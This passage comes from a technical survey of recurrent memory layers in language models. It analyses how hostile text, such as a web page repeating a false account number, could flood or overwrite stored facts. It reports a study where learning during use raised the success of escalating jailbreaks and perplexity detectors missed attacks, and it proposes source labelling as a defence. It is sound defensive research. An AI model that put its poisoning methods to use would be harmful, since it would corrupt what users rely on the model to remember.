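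Keys with a low average overlap can still sharply limit how many associations a memory holds. *TANSAR* (2026) simulated a memory that sums outer products, using artificial keys that were either random or arranged to resemble related concepts. The related keys had an average absolute overlap of only 0.047. At one fixed noise level, the memory held 257 associations with random keys but 58 with related keys. Subtracting the average key raised the latter number to 101. Noise depends on squared overlaps, so a few close pairs can cause much of it while barely changing the average.

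The relevant measurement for a targeted overwrite is how much the key of a fact overlaps, in each head, with the key of a later sentence that contradicts it. A brief search found no such measurements for trained DeltaNet models. The slot-sharing figures in the fifth section are similar, but they describe Sparse Delta Memory, which chooses its addresses differently.

### Attacks on models that learn during use

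The closest experiment on learning from hostile text tested a different kind of update. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on each user message and keep the changes until the conversation ends. Each attack was a series of twelve messages that moved step by step from a harmless request to a harmful one. The model learned from the first eleven, and the researchers then judged its answer to the last.

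The same models were also tested on the same messages with learning switched off. Across four models and 100 attacks, learning raised the share of successful attacks by an average of 13 percentage points. The increase was 22 points when an attack counted as successful if at least one of ten sampled answers succeeded. By that criterion, the share for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20% to 51%.

Feng and colleagues then kept the hostile messages in the conversation but trained the adapter on other text. Harmless text on the same topic removed most of the increase, as did harmful text on a different topic. Most of the extra risk therefore came from the particular text the model learned from. A filter on incoming messages flagged every attack before its final request. A detector based on changes in perplexity missed every successful attack on one model, Qwen3-8B. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety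 Guardrails* (2026) had proposed a detector of this kind and warned that it was unlikely to withstand attackers who adapted to it.

Titans also updates weights by gradient steps on the text it reads, so these results make attacks on it more plausible. However, Titans learns to return a value for a key, whereas an adapter learns to predict the next token. The experiment also measured compliance with harmful requests, not whether a stored fact survived.

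*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to a targeted overwrite. It studies classifiers that update themselves on incoming data, where the attacker tries to change the answers for inputs that carry a chosen mark without changing any others. These classifiers do not store a list of associations, so the paper does not show whether an attacker can target one fact in a language model's memory.

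Four searches of preprints found no test of flooding or targeted overwriting on Titans or other test-time-training layers. None of the searches named Gated DeltaNet, so a test on that model may exist. The paired design that Feng and colleagues used would suit such a test. A Titans model could read a fact and then a hostile passage, once with memory writes switched on during the passage and once with them off. Asking the model for that fact and several unrelated ones would show whether the passage had replaced one value or damaged the memory in general.

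## Which designs limit overwriting, and what do they cost?

Several recent designs reduce the damage that later text does to stored associations, usually with a small loss of speed or increase in memory use. Some weaken or narrow the writes, some keep exact copies of selected tokens, and one makes similar keys less alike. None distinguishes false corrections from true ones, because none uses information about where the text came from. The experiments in their papers measure ordinary recall, not resistance to attacks, so the claims below about flooding and hostile writes are inferences from the update rules unless a test is named.

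### Weaker writes to well-supported associations

The delta rule replaces a well-supported fact as easily as one stated only once. *Kalman Delta Networks* addresses this with the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements while tracking how uncertain the current estimate is. Beside S, the layer keeps a second matrix, P, which records the uncertainty in every direction that a key can take. Leaving out forgetting, a write is

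S ← S + (v − Sk)gᵀ, where g = Pk/(r + kᵀPk).

Here r is the assumed noise in the new value. Each write also lowers the uncertainty along its own key.

If P starts as the identity matrix and r is close to zero, the first write under a key has strength 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, so the memory returns the average of all the values it has received for that key. After twenty accurate statements of a fact, one false statement from an attacker would contribute only 1/21 of the returned value.

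The full filter would also protect old values from writes under similar keys. With r = 0.1 and a key overlap of 0.8, having stored the old pair once limits the change in its reading to 14% of the new write's residual, compared with 80% under the full-strength delta rule. Flooding the memory with new pairs would also erase old values more slowly. With r near zero and d = 128, the filter can store 128 values exactly in one pass if their keys are independent. After 256 random pairs, it keeps half of each value's signal on average, while the delta rule keeps 14% of the first value's signal.

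This protection takes a lot of storage and is slow to compute, because P has as many entries as a 128 by 128 memory and the layer has to update it one token at a time. *Kalman Delta Networks* therefore trains two approximations. The diagonal version keeps one uncertainty value for each coordinate of the key, and the isotropic version keeps one for the whole head.

The isotropic and diagonal versions both lose much of the filter's ability to protect one particular association. The isotropic version tracks uncertainty with a single number, so at any given time it protects every key equally. The diagonal version distinguishes keys only if they use different coordinates. If all 128 entries of every key have the same size, evidence about one key counts as evidence about all of them. Junk text would then make the layer write everything more weakly, which slows the overwriting but also weakens the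 storage of the next genuine statement. Both versions add some uncertainty at every token, so without new evidence a stored fact gradually becomes easier to change.

In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the diagonal version had a perplexity of 15.04 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.40 for Kimi Delta Attention. The diagonal version ran about as fast as Gated DeltaNet-2, and the isotropic version ran about as fast as Kimi Delta Attention.

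Measured write strengths suggest the protection is limited in practice. In a trained 750-million-parameter diagonal model, the average write removed 83% of the residual at its own key. That average comes from ordinary text, where many keys are new, so it does not measure how strongly the model writes when a sentence contradicts a well-supported fact.

### Separate strengths for erasing and writing

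Under the delta rule, β sets both how much old content a write removes and how much new content it adds. In Gated DeltaNet-2, Hatamizadeh and colleagues separate the two. Leaving out forgetting again, the update is

S ← S + (w∘v − S(b∘k))kᵀ,

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer computes the erase strengths b and the write strengths w from the current token, and each entry lies between 0 and 1. If every entry equals β, the update is the ordinary delta rule.

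The erase strengths control what a write subtracts, but the write still changes the value under every stored key that overlaps k. The first section's memory holds (1, 2) under (1, 0) and (3, 1) under (0, 1). If the layer writes the junk value (1, 4) under (0.6, 0.8) at full strength but erases only along the first coordinate, so b = (1, 0), the value under (0, 1) still changes, to (3.32, 3.24). The new key returns (3.4, 4.8) instead of (1, 4) because the layer did not remove all of the old content under that key.

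A model could learn to erase little when it adds new content, so that an old value stays in memory alongside a hostile one. It could also learn to write junk weakly. But the model computes the erasing and writing strengths from the token's internal representation, and nothing in the design makes them depend on whether a statement is trustworthy. If a hostile sentence produces strong erasing and strong writing, it replaces the old value just as it would under the delta rule.

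Most of the gain in recall came from the changes to erasing. On a test of retrieving one fact among several with competing keys, the full design scored 37.8% at 4,000 tokens, compared with 35.2% when only the key's coordinates had separate strengths and 30.6% when only the value's did. Without the step of reading before writing, the model's success at retrieving a long random code from 2,000 tokens fell from 89.8% to 72.1%.

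The advantage over Kimi Delta Attention persisted in a 31.6-billion-parameter model with some full attention layers, where the average score on general benchmarks rose from 61.3% to 62.7%. Training was only slightly slower. The risk of instability described in the third section may be the larger drawback.

*Gated Slot Attention-2* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the separate strengths to a two-stage memory. One stage corrects the value expected for a key, and the other corrects the key side of the association. The paper reports clear gains on long-context tests, but the extra correction doesn't use information about the source of the text either.

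### Correcting one number instead of a whole value

The Kronecker delta rule of Hartl and colleagues makes each write narrower. For keys and values of length one, its basic form is

S ← S + β(1 − vᵀSk)vkᵀ.

The score of the value v under the key k is vᵀSk. The rule moves this score towards 1 and leaves the rest of the reading unchanged, whereas the delta rule corrects every number in the reading. A write changes the score of another stored pair in proportion to the overlap between the keys times the overlap between the values, so the old score stays the same if either overlap is zero.

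This can prevent a correction from replacing the old value. Suppose the memory holds v under k and the text then gives an orthogonal value v′ under the same key. The score of v′ is zero, so a full-strength write adds all of it, and the memory returns v + v′. Repeating the statement adds nothing more, because the score of v′ is already 1. The new value can therefore tie with the old one but not outscore it, whether it comes from a hostile sentence or an honest correction. If the two values overlap by 0.5, the old one scores higher, at 1.25 to 1.

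To finish a correction, the layer has to erase the old value by writing it again with a target of 0 instead of 1. An attacker would need to know the old value, which isn't necessary with the ordinary delta rule.

The trained model, KronLSTM, loses part of this protection because its forget gate can weaken the old value before the new one arrives. It also uses separate strengths for erasing and writing, so repeating a value moves its score towards the write strength divided by the erase strength. With a write strength of 0.9 and an erase strength of 0.1, a hostile value repeated endlessly would reach a score of 9.

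When junk writes flood the memory, the basic rule preserves the old signal better than it keeps out noise. With random keys and values of 128 numbers, removing half of an old association takes about 11,400 full-strength junk writes, compared with 89 under the delta rule. But each junk value still adds noise to readings taken with overlapping keys, and this noise becomes as strong as the old signal after about 128 writes, as it does under the additive rule.

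In one test, Hartl and colleagues had models find a single fact among repeated sentences. KronLSTM succeeded 66.2% of the time at 4,000 tokens and 11.6% at 16,000, while Gated DeltaNet scored 100% and 99.2%. They attribute KronLSTM's failure to content building up under recurring keys, although they did not isolate the cause. KronLSTM did better than Gated DeltaNet in natural text, retrieving a long random code from 4,000 tokens 73.4% of the time, against 54.8%. It also trained 11% to 18% faster than Gated DeltaNet-2.

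Three teams ran the test with competing keys on purely recurrent models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | *Kalman Delta Networks* | Hartl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.8 | not tested | 28.0 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 28.0 | 26.6 | 20.8 |
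| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 37.8 | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Diagonal Kalman Delta Network | not tested | 33.8 | not tested |
| KronLSTM | not tested | not tested | 28.2 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the training lengths and test texts differed. Gated DeltaNet-2 beat Kimi Delta Attention in all three columns, but its large lead over the original Gated DeltaNet disappeared in Hartl and colleagues' comparison. Even the best of these models failed on most questions.

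### Exact copies of selected tokens

Another approach keeps a small cache of exact keys and values alongside the matrix. Later writes cannot alter a cached pair, but they can replace it with a new one.

Cui's HOLA adds a 64-token cache to each Gated DeltaNet layer. The cache keeps the tokens with the highest scores so far, where the score is β times the length of the residual. The model reads the cache with a softmax. With unit-length keys, this softmax would be nearly uniform, and a perfect match would receive only about 3.5% of the weight, so Cui scales up the keys and queries for the cache alone.

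In a model with 340 million parameters, HOLA reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 27.32 to 22.92, compared with 26.88 for a transformer, and increased peak memory by about 5%. It also retrieved a single fact from up to 32,000 tokens more reliably than Gated DeltaNet or a cache of recent tokens. The filler in that test was repetitive, which favors HOLA because repeated text leaves small residuals and isn't stored in the cache.

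An attacker could fill it with varied junk. A token's score stays fixed once the layer has written it, so the attacker needs only 64 tokens in a layer that score higher than the user's facts. Later text may score higher than earlier text. For values of length 1, the first fact written to an empty matrix has a residual of length 1. In a full matrix without a forget gate, a random new key also retrieves unrelated content, which raises the typical residual to about 1.4. At equal write strength, ordinary varied text would then push out the earliest facts. A trained model could counter this by writing important tokens more strongly.

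A contradiction also scores highly. If the memory returns v for a key and the text supplies an orthogonal v′ of the same length, the residual is again about 1.4, so a false contradiction may enter the cache more easily than the original statement did. If the cache holds both, a query that matches their shared key gives them equal weight.

*LoLA* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025) chooses which key-value pairs to cache by checking how well the matrix recalls them. The model holds recent tokens in a sliding window. When a pair leaves the window, the model reads the matrix with the pair's key and measures the distance between the output and the true value. It caches the pairs with the largest errors and adds the others to the matrix. At each update it scores the cached pairs again, because the matrix has changed.

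LoLA needs no further training. At 4,000 tokens, it raised the success rate at retrieving a hidden passkey from 0.6% to 97.4%, with a cache 4.6 times smaller than that of Llama 3.1 8B, the transformer from which McDermott and colleagues made their base model. That base model had trained on sequences of only about 1,000 tokens and could hardly do the task without LoLA. The result therefore shows that a cache can preserve one important item when the underlying memory is poor, but not how many it could preserve when there are many.

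LoLA scores the pairs again, so junk that the matrix can now recall may leave the cache. This gives LoLA some protection that HOLA lacks. Varied junk that the matrix recalls badly would stay, and any genuine pair it displaced would move into the matrix permanently. Repetition may also help an attacker. If the cache keeps ten copies of a false value and one of the true value, all under the same key, the false value receives ten elevenths of the weight.

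### How far apart can keys be?

All of these designs would have less interference to manage if the keys did not overlap. The Welch bound, which the second section used as a floor on noise, also limits the overlaps themselves. For N keys of length one in d dimensions, with N greater than d, the largest overlap μ between any two of them, ignoring its sign, must satisfy

μ² ≥ (N − d)/(d(N − 1)).

The bound follows from the table of all overlaps, KᵀK. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N, and at most d of them are above zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when d of them are equal to N/d and the rest are zero, so it is at least N²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the N diagonal entries leaves at least N²/d − N for the N(N − 1) overlaps between different keys. Dividing by N(N − 1) gives a lower bound on the average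 squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average.

For d = 128, the floor is 0.063 with 256 keys and 0.083 with 1,000, and it never exceeds 0.088. Most sets of keys cannot reach it, because every pair must have the same overlap, ignoring sign, and the keys must cover all dimensions evenly. Such arrangements exist only for special values of N and d.

Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026) show in *Kernelized Linear Attention* that the number of dimensions needed to limit overlap depends heavily on how the keys are arranged. To keep every overlap among 100,000 keys at or below 0.05, the bound requires at least 399 dimensions. A known construction achieves this with 802, while random keys need about 18,400.

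The floor on overlap makes some interference unavoidable once a memory holds more than d keys, so it matters for flooding. It has little to do with targeted overwriting, because an overlap of 0.09 is far below the 0.62 needed for one full-strength write to put a new value ahead of the stored one. Keys overlap that much when a model treats two sentences as being about the same thing, which is not mathematically necessary.

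The main variants of Ghriss and Chakraborty's design, KATA, use the second-degree polynomial features described in the sixth section. These features change the similarity between keys by squaring every overlap, which the extra random features that Zhang and colleagues studied cannot do. They also make the memory about 65 times as large when keys have 128 numbers. KATA does not reach the Welch bound and is not meant to.

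Squaring the overlaps between keys considerably weakens random interference. In an additive memory with keys of 128 numbers, the noise from random writes matches the signal after about 5,500 writes instead of 128. But squared overlaps are never negative, so they cannot cancel. An attacker could therefore bias the whole memory towards a chosen value without knowing any stored key. Writing that value under 128 random keys would add about as much of it to every reading as there is of the stored value.

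In a recall test, one KATA variant kept 98.5% accuracy on texts 16 times longer than its training texts. Several variants also beat Gated DeltaNet at returning values for repeated keys. That task rewards updating, so a high score does not show that a variant can resist a hostile update. In language models with 340 million parameters, some variants predicted text noticeably worse than others.

Sparse Delta Memory, described in the fifth section, also reduces overlap, but by giving different keys different slots. Neither design separates two statements about the same subject, and separating them would lose the information that one updates the other.

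### One write can be a correction or an attack

In all these designs, as with the delta rule in the fourth section, a true correction and a false one with the same inputs leave the memory in the same state. A rule can favour the older value or the newer one, but it must do so whether the correction is true or false.

The table shows what each rule returns for a key that appears in the text with one value and later with a new, orthogonal one, without forgetting and with nothing else in the memory. Each cell gives the weights of the old and new values, in that order.

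| Rule | Old once, new once | Old once, new ten times | Old ten times, new once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, β = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Full Kalman filter, r near zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.09 |
| Kronecker, basic form | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Exact cache that keeps every copy | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.09 |

The delta rule is the only design that applies a correction at once, and the only one in which a single hostile sentence can erase a fact stated ten times. With the Kalman filter, that sentence would change the stored fact very little, but so would a true correction. The filter also gives the most weight to the claim repeated most often. If an attacker's web page came first and stated a false account number ten times, the user's one correct statement would barely change what was stored.

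Keeping both values leaves the choice between them to later layers, which could make it if the values themselves contain some information about where they came from.

### Labelling text by its source

The software that assembles a model's input could supply this missing information, since it usually tracks which tokens come from the user and which from a web page. It could label each token with its source, and the layer could use the label to set its write strength or to limit which memory the token can change. None of the designs in this section has such a label or any write permissions, though other fast-weight models might.

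One option is to include the source in the key. Suppose 60% of each key's squared length describes the subject and 40% the source, and that the source parts for the user and the web page are orthogonal. Two statements about the same subject, one from each source, then overlap by 0.6. If the user's statement is stored first and the page's is then written at full strength, a query with the user's label returns 0.64 of the user's value and 0.6 of the page's. A query with no source label returns 0.31 of the user's value and 0.77 of the page's, so the design protects the user's value only when the query includes the user's label.

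Separate memories for web pages and the user would be safer, because text from a page could not alter anything in the user's matrix. However, each head would need twice the storage, and the model would have to learn which matrix to use for each question. The software could also copy the memory before the model reads a page and restore it afterwards. This takes little storage and computation because the memory has a fixed size, but it also discards everything useful from the page.

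The software has to supply the label. If a model infers the source from the text, as a learned write strength might, an attacker can imitate the wording of a trusted source. The attack detectors in the previous section may have the same weakness, since they judge text or its effects on a model.

Even a label that nobody can forge identifies only where a token came from, and information moves between tokens. Above the first layer, the representation of a user's later question can already contain information from the page. The assistant may also repeat the page's false account number in a summary. If the software labels the assistant's own words as trusted, the false number then enters the protected memory.
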